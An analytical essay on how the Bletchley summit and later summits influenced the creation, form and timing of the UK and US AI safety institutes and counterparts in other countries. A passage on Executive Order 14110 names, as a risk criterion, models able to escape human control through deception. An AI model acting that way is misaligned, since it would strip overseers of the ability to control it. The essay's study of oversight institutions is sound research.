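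According to *How Refreshing?*, an assessment by the London defence think tank RUSI, ministers had by then named a taskforce in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of Britain's foreign and defence strategy published on 13 March. Later that month, *Understanding Foundation Models* (2023), by the technology company Roke, described the plan as a way for government and industry to develop the country's AI capabilities together.

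On 24 April Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave the taskforce £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* emphasised "sovereign" capability and broad adoption across the economy. The government planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. The taskforce would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, on the model of the Covid vaccine taskforce.

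Safety was already part of the plan before the summit. Officials wanted Britain to be "a global standard bearer for AI safety", and Donelan promised that the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability. But her reason was that people and businesses would then trust AI enough to adopt it. A taskforce with that aim would have more reason to check whether a hospital chatbot gave accurate answers than whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

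In its March 2023 white paper, the government also called it "premature" to regulate foundation models and warned that doing so could stifle innovation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Because of ChatGPT, ministers had decided they needed a taskforce, but they did not yet treat catastrophic risk as urgent.

### The Downing Street meeting

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The three chief executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce, which would help improve public services and develop approaches to safety that other countries could draw on. Sunak presented Britain as well placed to lead the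 international discussion, and pointed to what the G7 had agreed a few days earlier. The statement does not mention a summit.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, based on two people with knowledge of the meeting. After a polite discussion of the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks of AI and why they had signed a declaration that compared it to pandemics and nuclear war. By this account, Sunak issued the first invitations to Britain's planned November summit at that meeting, and his visitors promised his government the early access to their models that the taskforce needed for testing.

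The dates do not quite fit. The declaration TIME describes is evidently the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The three men could have signed it before its release, and Sunak could have seen it early, but TIME does not date the signatures. TIME's sources may instead have mixed up their memories of the meeting and the following week's news.

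The joint statement confirms that existential risk came up at the meeting, whatever had prompted Sunak to ask. The statement on extinction cannot have prompted the meeting, because it had not yet been published, but it could have influenced what Sunak did between the meeting and his announcement of the summit on 7 June. Earlier warnings could have influenced both the meeting and what he did afterwards. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in Parliament when he argued for tougher rules.

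It is also unclear who first proposed the summit. TIME reports that Sunak issued the invitation, while Ritchie and colleagues write that the chief executives argued Britain could lead an international summit. Both could be true, since the executives might have encouraged an idea that officials already had. A House of Lords committee had already suggested in 2018 that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Two days after the Downing Street meeting, Sunak saw Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. The UK government's official account, *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), has only a general line about possible international collaboration. Either the government had not settled its plans or it was saving the news for Sunak's trip to Washington.

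### When the purpose changed

On the day of the Downing Street meeting, the junior minister Paul Scully (2023) still described the taskforce as "responsible for accelerating the UK's capability" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. He repeated the April press release almost word for word, so the answer is weak evidence of Downing Street's thinking, though it does suggest that nobody had yet rewritten the official description.

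Officials had rewritten the taskforce's remit by 18 June, when the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research "in the run up to" the summit a key focus for the coming months. It still mentioned growth and better public services, but not the pilots. Hogarth had signed the March letter and argued publicly against a race to build artificial general intelligence, so he would have been an odd choice to run a procurement programme.

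The emphasis therefore shifted to safety between 24 May and 18 June, a period of less than four weeks in which Sunak also announced the summit. ChatGPT's release half a year earlier explains why Britain had a taskforce, but the shift to safety must have a more recent cause.

One possible explanation is the summit itself. As host of the world's first AI safety summit, the government would have needed to show its guests some expertise of its own, and the taskforce was its only suitable body. The June press release fits this explanation well, since officials tied the safety research directly to the summit.

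The other possible explanation is that Sunak decided in late May or early June that Britain should specialise in AI safety, then redirected the taskforce and called the summit as two parts of that policy. About three weeks after the Downing Street meeting, he told a London technology conference that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had also advised on the taskforce since April. He became its vice-chair in September, expressly to unite its work with the summit preparations.

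If a single decision led to both the summit and the taskforce's turn to safety, the taskforce would probably have made that turn without the summit. The joint statement of 24 May supports this reading, because it already described an international safety role for the taskforce two weeks before the summit became public. This evidence is weaker if TIME is right that Britain was already planning a summit by then, since officials could have written that line with the summit in mind. Minutes from Downing Street might settle the matter. Without them, a common cause is the better explanation, mainly because so few people decided on both the summit and the turn to safety within such a short time.

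However, the taskforce got its £100 million and direct line to the prime minister a month before the meeting, so the meeting led to its safety policy but did not create the taskforce itself. Even if the summit and the turn to safety had the same origin, the summit could still have affected the taskforce over the next five months.

Sunak's politics help to explain why the institute studied models but did not regulate them. He wanted growth from technology and was reluctant to legislate. In a speech at the Royal Society shortly before Bletchley, he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. An institute without regulatory powers suited this position because it let him respond to the warnings while putting off legislation.

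### Working to a deadline

By September the taskforce was clearly working towards the summit. On 12 September Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (transcript: *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He had been in the job for 11 weeks and had hired ten people with expertise in frontier AI, although companies could offer such researchers ten times the pay. He said he would spend the £100 million mainly on recruiting more of them, whereas in April officials had planned to spend it on infrastructure and procurement.

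Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, asked whether the taskforce now existed to reduce risks rather than to create opportunities. Hogarth replied that it was "a sequencing challenge". People at the leading companies had begun to point to dangers in cybersecurity and biosecurity, so he would deal with those first and build up the other work in parallel. That reason for putting safety first did not depend on the summit, but he also gave one that did: the summit was seven weeks away, and he wanted to be ready to deliver on the prime minister's mandate.

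At the same hearing Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had led the AI Council's briefing, asked why this security work was not in the Ministry of Defence. He pointed out that the United States had recently set up an AI taskforce under its deputy secretary of defense. The British body could plausibly have been a defence unit too. Such a unit could have tested models for their use in cyberattacks or weapons, but it would probably have published less and hired fewer people from universities. It would also have been much harder to present to 28 countries as a model to copy.

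The government had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a government statement to Parliament on 19 September, explained that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier. It also announced an advisory board with a strong security presence, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, alongside the AI researchers Bengio and Paul Christiano. Although the taskforce had become a safety body in practice, it formally kept much of its April remit, including the aims of strengthening British AI capability and using frontier models in the public sector.

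### The institute

Hogarth had described the opportunities of AI as something to develop alongside safety. Seven weeks later, in the week of the summit, the government split the taskforce's work between the new institute and the technology department. The institute would continue the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the department would keep the work of finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) dates Sunak's announcement of the institute to 26 October, six days before Bletchley opened. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), came out on the day of the launch, and Donelan wrote to the Lords committee on 2 November to explain the change. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), a report for the trade publication Civil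 Service World, led with the division of work.

Ministers also promised that the institute would receive as much each year until the end of the decade as the taskforce's 2024–25 funding, provided it could show that it still needed that much. This was a weaker guarantee than a budget fixed in law, but much stronger than April's "initial start-up funding".

Hogarth later gave the summit a large share of the credit. His February 2024 progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), described how the government had published a paper on AI risks just before the summit and how the taskforce had opened the summit with demonstrations. He wrote that this led ministers to "double down on the bet they had made" and put the taskforce on a longer-term basis. He also listed the institute among the things the summit had started.

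Sunak announced the institute before anyone at Bletchley saw a demonstration, so the demonstrations cannot have prompted the announcement. Preparing for the summit may have influenced its timing, however. Officials who had to give world leaders something to see would have had a strong reason to decide the taskforce's future by the end of October, and no other known deadline fell that week. In the founding paper, ministers gave a different reason, that the need for safe and reliable AI had "only become more pressing". That was presumably true, but it does not explain the timing, because it would have been just as true in January.

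The summit also added to the institute's duties. The institute would provide the secretariat for Bengio's report. It would share test results with other countries where this was safe and appropriate, "as agreed at the AI Safety Summit". Ministers presented the institute as Britain's contribution to the testing plan that leaders had backed that afternoon. But the institute was already doing its core work of testing and research.

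The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* included endorsements from the American, Canadian, Japanese and Singaporean governments and from seven technology companies, while the German government was "interestedly taking notice". Most of these statements required nothing of the speakers, but Britain also agreed partnerships on safety testing with Singapore and the new American institute. Without a summit, it would have struggled to collect so many endorsements in one afternoon.

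The evidence on recruitment is thinner. Ministers had brought in David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, to help plan research in the run-up to the summit, and he returned to academia after about six months. The deadline seems to have helped bring about his appointment, though the gain was temporary. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers. Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which had risen from 150 in November to 168 in January. Most of that experience had therefore arrived before or around the summit, which would fit with the deadline having sped up hiring. But any new team with £100 million would have grown fastest at the start, and Hogarth thought people joined because the work was important.

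### Without a summit

Only the funding, the reporting line, Clifford's role as an adviser and a general promise to work on safety clearly came before Sunak announced the Bletchley summit. The government appointed Hogarth 11 days after the announcement, and Hogarth recruited his researchers after that. People who doubt the summit's influence usually point out that the funding and the staff came first, but if the comparison is with a world in which nobody planned a summit, this is true only of the funding.

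Those precursors still make it likely that Britain would have had some public body testing advanced models by the end of 2024. There was demand for one outside Sunak's circle. On 13 June, in *A New National Purpose*, Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI (Blair and Hague, 2023). They wanted it to become the "brain" of a British and an international regulator, and thought that £100 million was too little for the scale of the coming change. Their report appeared six days after the summit was announced, so they had probably done most of the work before the announcement. Under this sort of pressure, and with the taskforce already in place, the government could easily have gone on to set up a testing body.

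But without Bletchley, the next step would probably have come later and been less clearly focused on safety. The taskforce might have kept its public-service pilots alongside its safety research, and ministers could have waited until the start-up money ran down before deciding the taskforce's future. Even a short delay could have mattered, because Sunak called an election for July 2024 and lost. If he had not made the institute permanent eight months earlier, his successors could have inherited a temporary project closely tied to a defeated prime minister and let it lapse without having to close a permanent body.

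Even if the summit only brought the decision forward by a year, it might have determined whether the institute existed at all, because the election would otherwise have come first. But Labour might well have made the taskforce permanent too.

### A new government

Labour's record suggests that it would at least have considered doing so. After Bletchley, Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" and demanded binding rules for companies building powerful AI. Labour's manifesto promised such rules. The opposition was criticising Sunak for doing too little about AI safety, so the institute had few political enemies.

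In office, Labour kept the institute but delayed the promised bill, which had still not reached Parliament by January 2025. Kyle, now technology secretary, asked Clifford to write a plan for the economic opportunities of AI, which maintained support for the institute's evaluations. That January, Kyle cited Britain's leadership on AI safety as a reason to lead on the opportunities too. TIME reported that the institute had tested 16 models by then.

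This may be partly because the institute was much easier to keep than the promise. As TIME pointed out, a government that hopes for investment from AI companies has a reason not to antagonise them, and the companies took part in the institute's tests voluntarily. Some of them had also come to respect it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that this one moved as fast as a start-up.

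The institute's survival therefore shows that its support at home went well beyond Sunak and his party. This makes it more plausible that Britain would have built something similar without a summit. It does not prove it, because in July 2024 Labour inherited an established institute with researchers, international partners and a reputation, some of which came from Bletchley. Labour also took office seven months before the Paris summit, while the series was still mainly about safety. Its decision to keep the institute shows that the institute could outlast the prime minister who founded it, which is an easier test than outlasting the summits' focus on safety.

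## The US AI Safety Institute

Vice-President Harris announced an American AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI. She was speaking at the US embassy in London the day before she was due to join Sunak's summit, according to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Frank's debrief for CSIS counted the institute among the summit's results, but the US government presented it as a way to carry out the order.

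Britain could turn an existing taskforce into an institute, but the American institute began as a plan for a new unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. The summit might have influenced what this unit would do, whether it became a separate institute with the same name as Britain's, or only when Harris announced it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

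### What Biden asked of NIST

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, more than four months before Sunak announced the summit. The framework gave NIST a role in AI safety, but not the job of testing companies' models.

In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave NIST 270 days, or until late July 2024, to extend this work. The agency had to write a generative AI companion to the framework and more guidance on secure software. It also had to start developing benchmarks for AI capabilities, especially harmful ones in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Finally, it had to write red-teaming guidelines for developers and help provide them with test environments.

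The guidelines were mainly for "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines as large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. A model could qualify by making it much easier for non-experts to produce a biological weapon, by automating powerful cyberattacks, or by being able to escape human control through deception. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to make companies report to the government their plans for such models and the results of their own red-teaming, which would follow NIST's methods. Until officials set other criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

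Biden gave the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, a more direct role in testing. It had to build its own tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to consult outside evaluators in assessing how far AI could help people make such weapons. National-security concerns were therefore already leading the government to examine some models for dangerous capabilities, whether or not NIST had an institute.

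The order does not provide for an AI safety institute. The closest it comes is a statement of principle that AI safety requires "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" for testing systems before use. Biden created other bodies in the order, including a White House AI council, a safety and security advisory board for Homeland Security and an AI task force at the health department. He also told the National Science Foundation to add at least four AI research institutes to the 25 it already funded.

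The order would have been an obvious place to create a safety institute at NIST if the White House had already decided on one. The omission is only moderate evidence that the White House hadn't decided, because the commerce secretary could set up a unit inside NIST without a presidential order, and the White House might have saved the announcement for London.

### The announcement in London

The Commerce Department's press release on the day of the order, *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, also left out the institute. It said that NIST's experts would "lead technical work on AI safety for the U.S. government", listed the agency's new tasks, and mentioned that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo would attend the summit later that week.

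Two days later, the department made the institute its main announcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) described it as a body that Biden had directed the department to set up to support the department's duties under the order. Harris's staff described the institute more fully in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), so the two plans can be compared.

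| Element | Executive order, 30 October | Institute, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and benchmarks | NIST develops them | The institute develops them |
| Red-teaming | NIST writes guidelines, and developers test their models | The institute also conducts evaluations, including red-teaming |
| Test environments | NIST helps to provide them with other agencies | The institute provides them |
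| International work | The Commerce Department works with allies on standards | The institute also works with similar bodies abroad, including Britain's |
| Separate safety institute | None | Yes, inside NIST |

Officials could have agreed on the institute weeks earlier without disclosing it, or only in the last few days. Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October, and on the same day the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023) said that Harris would give a "major policy speech" in London on 1 November. By 26 October at the latest, American officials knew about the British plan and had a speech they could use to respond to it.

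Raimondo's speech at Bletchley, published as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), is the closest thing to a first-hand explanation. In one sentence, she welcomed the British institute and announced that the United States would "create its own", which would "fulfill priorities of the Executive Order". That sentence supports both explanations. She did not say why NIST needed a separate institute for this work, or when her department had decided to create one.

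The official statements from that week do not settle the matter. A dated draft of the plan might, or a precise account from Raimondo or Ben Buchanan, then the White House's adviser on AI. An early draft with a different name would be especially useful, because it would show that the decision to create a unit was separate from the decision to match the British one.

### Function, form and date

Most of the institute's work would have gone ahead without a summit, because Biden had already ordered it. The summit may have prompted the order, since he signed it nearly five months after Sunak's announcement. But the White House was drafting the order by July and had domestic reasons to act, and the order's section on international work does not mention the summit. Harris's plans for the institute also reflected the administration's wider concerns. They included technical guidance for regulators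 on watermarking, algorithmic discrimination and privacy, none of which was a priority for the British institute.

The summit more plausibly explains why the institute would conduct evaluations itself, the one important task that the order had not given to NIST. Hogarth's taskforce in Britain was already building a team to do this, and the day after Harris spoke, leaders at Bletchley backed state-led testing. American officials may well have widened NIST's role so that the new institute could work with the British one as an equal. But no published document shows this, and testing could have grown out of NIST's work on benchmarks anyway. Without the summit, the government's own tests would probably have stayed mostly with the Energy Department and focused on weapons.

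The evidence that the summit influenced the institute's form is stronger. The British and American governments announced bodies with the same name within a week of each other, and the American officials referred to the British one when announcing theirs. If they had only wanted to carry out the order, they could have given the work to NIST's existing staff, or to a new programme or centre. Their choice of a named institute is much easier to explain if they wanted a counterpart to Britain's.

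Rivalry with Britain could have led the United States to the same choice. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, wrote that the American announcements "threatened to overshadow" Britain's claim to lead on AI safety. James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, played this down, telling Perrigo, "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing." The British institute and the summit gave Washington a reason to have its own institute, whether it wanted to cooperate with London or avoid being outdone.

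Later official accounts credit the order with the institute's creation. When Raimondo chose the institute's leaders in February 2024, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* repeated that Biden had directed its creation to support the department's work under the order. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House. In the Commerce Department's announcement, Biden's economic adviser Lael Brainard said Kelly had been "a key contributor to the design and implementation" of the order. The department's review of the order's first year listed the institute among the results, along with an AI safety consortium of about 280 members.

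These accounts are good evidence that the institute was part of the administration's domestic programme. They are weaker evidence about why it took the form it did, because Biden's officials had as much reason to credit his order as British ministers had to credit their summit. Kelly's background is some evidence that the people behind the order regarded the institute as theirs. But they could have designed the order for domestic reasons and then copied the British format days or weeks later.

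The summit almost certainly determined the date of the announcement. The White House presented the institute as part of Harris's visit, and Raimondo announced it again at the summit itself. The order gave NIST until the following July to finish its main tasks, so no known domestic deadline required an announcement on 1 November.

The summit may have brought forward the institute's announcement by several months but its work by very little. Harris announced only a plan, and the institute had no director until three months later. By then NIST had less than six months left to meet Biden's deadline, and it would have needed a team for that work even without the summit.

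Without Bletchley, NIST would probably have set up a programme or centre in the first half of 2024 to write guidelines and benchmarks. It would have needed outside experts, so it would likely also have formed something like the consortium. NIST would more likely have named the programme or centre after standards, evaluation or "trustworthy" AI, a word in the order's title, than called it a safety institute.

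The summits' influence is clearer in the institute's work abroad. At Bletchley, Raimondo promised a formal partnership with the British institute. When the two governments signed the agreement the following April, she called it "the culmination of that commitment", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*. In May she used the opening of the Seoul summit to publish the institute's strategy and announce plans for a global network, according to the department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The two institutes might have worked together anyway, but Raimondo made her promise before the American institute had any staff.

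### Little money and a larger role

The summit gave the institute prominence but did not secure much funding from Congress. In March 2024 the institute received $10 million. TIME put the British institute's budget at around ten times the American institute's, which worked from "moldy offices in Maryland and Colorado". The Biden administration asked for more money, but congressional appropriators responded with further cuts.

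Congress had passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records, and later a law under which federal agencies list their own uses of AI. But legislators who were reluctant to fund an existing institute would probably not have created one in 2023 or 2024. Without the summit, the push for a separate body would have had to come from the White House or the Commerce Department, where officials already had the order to carry out.

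The small budget also fits the idea that the summit was mainly an occasion to announce the institute. Announcing an institute inside an existing agency was cheap, and Harris could do it without waiting for Congress. The administration may still have been serious, since it tried to get more money.

Biden gave the institute a larger role a year after Bletchley, in a national-security memorandum on AI. In the executive order, he had told his staff to prepare the memorandum mainly to guide the military and intelligence agencies and to address adversaries' hostile uses of AI. The version he issued in October 2024 also covered the institute. TIME reported that he tasked the institute with testing new frontier models for safety and working with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

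The memorandum is evidence that demand for government testing did not depend on the summits. Biden had commissioned it before Bletchley opened, and the agencies involved had their own reasons to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon. If NIST had had no institute, he could have given this work to the Energy Department or the NSA. The summit's influence on the institute's form may therefore have mattered more by late 2024 than at the start, because it helped put a civilian agency in a position to take on the testing.

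### After Biden's order

Before Trump took office in January 2025, it was unclear whether the institute would survive. TIME noted that many Republicans were hostile to bodies that might hold back economic growth, and that Elon Musk was about to help lead an effort to cut federal spending. But Musk had long worried about advanced AI, and many rank-and-file Republicans supported more regulation focused on national security.

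Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, so the institute lost the order it was meant to carry out. In a further order, he told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025). His administration also scrapped plans to send institute staff to the Paris summit and refused to sign the final statement there. If the institute had depended on Biden's order or on American support for the summits' safety agenda, this would have been the time to close it.

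Instead, in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he still wanted the centre to evaluate commercial models and make sure they met national-security standards. The Commerce Department also asked it to represent American interests abroad and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

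Lutnick kept the evaluations, which had the strongest domestic support, and dropped the name that the institute had shared with Britain's. This fits the view that the summit influenced the institute's form more than its function. The name change alone is weak evidence, because Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that February. The change in the American institute's international role is stronger evidence. Raimondo had wanted it to work towards common approaches with its partners, whereas Lutnick's department wanted it to protect American companies from other governments' rules.

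The body most likely survived because of its national security work, the part of its mission that Lutnick defended. Its low cost must have helped. But keeping a small centre is easier than founding one, so its survival does not show that the Trump administration would have created it. Without the summit, Trump's officials might have inherited only a set of NIST guidelines and some testing at the Energy Department. They could still have built something similar once they became worried about what the models could do, though probably later.

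In October 2026 the body changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the administration planned to move three of the centre's officials to the White House. The OpenAI incident disclosed in July and the White House accord of September are more likely reasons for this new attention than an AI summit, since none was near. The move could give the centre's staff more influence over policy but could also leave fewer experienced people at NIST to do the testing.

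## Institutes in other countries and the EU AI Office

After Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, at least nine other countries founded one or gave the title to an existing body. The European Union opened an AI Office that does similar work and also enforces the law. Most of these governments acted within a few months of a summit, but that would be likely even if they had chosen dates at random, because no date between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits was more than about six months from a summit.

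| Body | Announced or founded | Nearest summit | New or existing | Reason or task the government gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Bletchley, three months earlier | New, inside an existing IT agency | Evaluations and standards |
| EU AI Office | First half of 2024 | Seoul | New, inside the European Commission | To carry out the AI Act |
| Canada's institute | April 2024 | Seoul, a month later | New, inside the innovation ministry | Part of a plan to secure "Canada's AI advantage" |
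| Singapore's institute | May 2024 | Seoul, the same month | Existing centre, opened in 2022 | More work on safety and evaluations |
| South Korea's institute | May 2024 | Seoul, the same month | New, under a state research institute | Unclear |
| Chinese AI Safety Network | By September 2024 | Seoul | Group of existing organisations | Few links to the government |
| India's institute | 30 January 2025 | Paris, under two weeks later | New, with existing universities as partners | Ethical and safe use of AI, with research on Indian data |
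| France's institute (INESIA) | 31 January 2025 | Paris, under two weeks later | New, though France already had an evaluation centre | Evaluation and security |
| Australia's institute | 25 November 2025 | New Delhi, three months later | New, inside the industry department | Unclear |
| Germany's institute | 8 June 2026 | New Delhi, four months earlier | New, but two existing agencies form its core | To assess the risks and opportunities of AI models |
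| Malaysia's institute | 2026 | New Delhi | New | Public confidence, and becoming a regional hub |

Where the last column gives only a task, the government's reason for founding the body is unclear.

### Hosts and deadlines

All four countries that hosted a summit founded an institute. Britain, South Korea and France announced theirs around the time of their own summits. India announced its institute a year before its own summit, but shortly before the Paris summit and a day before France announced its institute.

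A host has good reasons to do this. It wants something to show its guests, as Britain did in 2023, and it cannot easily ask other governments to build testing bodies if it has none. But countries that care about AI are also more likely to offer to host, so some of these governments might have founded an institute anyway. This is less likely for France, which did not put safety first. However, Araujo and colleagues' October 2024 survey of the institutes already listed a French AI evaluation centre, so the Paris summit may have affected the new institute's date and name more than its work.

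India had been preparing an institute for months, so the Paris summit was probably just a convenient date. On 7 October 2024 its technology ministry consulted Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others about the institute, which would work on standards and identifying risks, not on regulation. The government could also draw on 200 million rupees it had set aside for safe and trusted AI within its national AI programme.

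Canada's deputy prime minister announced C$50 million for an institute on 7 April 2024, about six weeks before the Seoul summit, in a speech on the country's AI industry. The government founded the institute that November. South Korea founded its own the same month, when the international network of institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco. The meeting may have hurried both governments, which would otherwise have attended without an institute.

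### Bodies with older roots

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre opened at Nanyang Technological University in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, with about $37 million. In May 2024 the government designated it as the country's AI safety institute. Araujo and colleagues saw this as an attempt to follow the first institutes' model, but could not establish whether the centre had really become a safety institute. Without the summits, Singapore would almost certainly still have had the centre, but probably not the title, which is mainly useful when other countries have institutes to work with.

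Of all these bodies, the EU AI Office is the hardest to attribute to the summits. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Araujo and colleagues date the EU's plans for an institution to govern AI to the same year. The Commission opened the office in the first half of 2024, with €46.5 million in set-up funding. Its staff can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and pursue fines, powers that had to come from legislation rather than a summit.

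The 2021 plans do not explain why the office has a unit for AI safety. They predate ChatGPT, and a body for governing AI in general did not need one. Alarm at the new models explains the unit at least as well as the Bletchley summit does. The summits' clearest contribution was to the office's role abroad. By the time of the Seoul summit, according to CSIS, the EU had suggested that the office would serve as its safety institute, and in July 2024 the office's staff held a technical dialogue with the American institute. Even without the summits, though, the Americans would have wanted to talk to an office that was about to regulate their companies.

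The summits' influence on Japan is harder to judge. Japan led the Hiroshima Process, which shows that it was interested in advanced AI before Bletchley, but it founded a testing body only in February 2024, under the same name as the British and American institutes. Japan's own diplomacy explains its interest, but it probably took the institute's name and format from the UK.

Araujo and colleagues credited the British process with heavily influencing Japan's institute, but that process included the taskforce as well as the summit. Japan could therefore have copied the taskforce and its successor without a summit. Araujo and colleagues also wrote that explaining why such institutes emerged was "beyond the scope" of their brief, so their view of British influence is an informed judgement that they did not test against other explanations.

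### How policies spread

Governments often copy each other's policies, usually without a summit. Political scientists call this *policy diffusion* and commonly distinguish four ways it happens.

*Learning* means adopting a policy because it has worked elsewhere. A government that is learning tends to wait for results, study them and keep only the parts that suit it. Japan and Canada could not have learned much in this sense, because the British institute was three months old when Japan founded its own and five months old when Canada announced one. By 2026, governments had far more to study. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reported that the British institute had drawn international attention for testing Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before their release.

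*Imitation* means copying a policy because respected countries have it, whether or not it works. Imitators usually act quickly and keep the name, even if they do different work. The early institutes fit this description fairly well, as does the Chinese AI Safety Network, which some analysts have described as China's equivalent of an institute. Araujo and colleagues found that the network had an English-language website but no Chinese one, and they could not tell whether its members were doing anything they would not have done anyway. A separate organisation, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, uses the English short name Beijing-AISI. These names were evidently useful abroad, but they are little evidence of demand for such a body in Beijing.

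*Competition* means adopting a policy to avoid losing investment, talent or prestige to a rival. The best evidence would be officials naming the rival or what they hoped to gain. Malaysia comes close. Its government said it wanted the new institute to strengthen public confidence and make the country a regional hub for AI safety, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*, a report on the technology site Lowyat.NET. Neighbouring Singapore had already had an AI safety institute for about two years.

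*Pressure* means that another government, an international body or a company makes a country worse off for not acting. This would probably take the form of a condition attached to aid, trade or access to models. No one is known to have imposed such a condition on a country without an institute. The closest thing is a promise made in front of other governments, as at Seoul, which is mild pressure.

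A summit can help with all four by letting ministers watch a demonstration, compare their countries with others or sign a joint document, but none of them requires a summit. Japanese officials, for example, could have read about the British institute in its own publications.

The Bletchley summit probably made the British institute appear earlier or made it more likely to survive. If so, the summit also deserves some indirect credit for every institute that later followed the British model, even those set up by governments that paid no attention to the summits. It deserves less credit where more causes other than the summit contributed along the way.

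### Germany's two-year delay

In May 2024 Germany signed the Seoul statement of intent, in which governments promised to support the development of institutes and links between them. It founded no institute in the two years that followed. On 8 June 2026 its National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to create one.

Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, treated Germany's decision to set up an institute as carrying out the Seoul commitment. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, wrote in a position paper that the government now planned to honour its promise. If they are right, the summit led to the decision, but after a very long delay.

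Events just before the decision help explain the delay. Wählisch (2026) wrote in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the issue gained wider attention in Germany during a debate about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that attackers might use against the country's financial system. Mythos had found software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, and the German government at first had no access to it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, wanted the institute's experts to test models like Mythos quickly and cited the British institute as an example.

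Germans had asked for an institute before Mythos. *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register by Kira, a centre for AI risks, records a campaign from March 2025 for an institute "on the international model". Germany had a foreign example, a promise and a lobbying campaign, but the government did not act until Mythos alarmed it.

Competition played some part too. In a press statement the day after the decision, Bitkom (2026) said that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* reported that Alexander Dobrindt, the interior minister, said the institute would help Germany catch up internationally in AI. The institute began work without a photo call, and neither Dobrindt nor Wildberger is reported to have mentioned Seoul.

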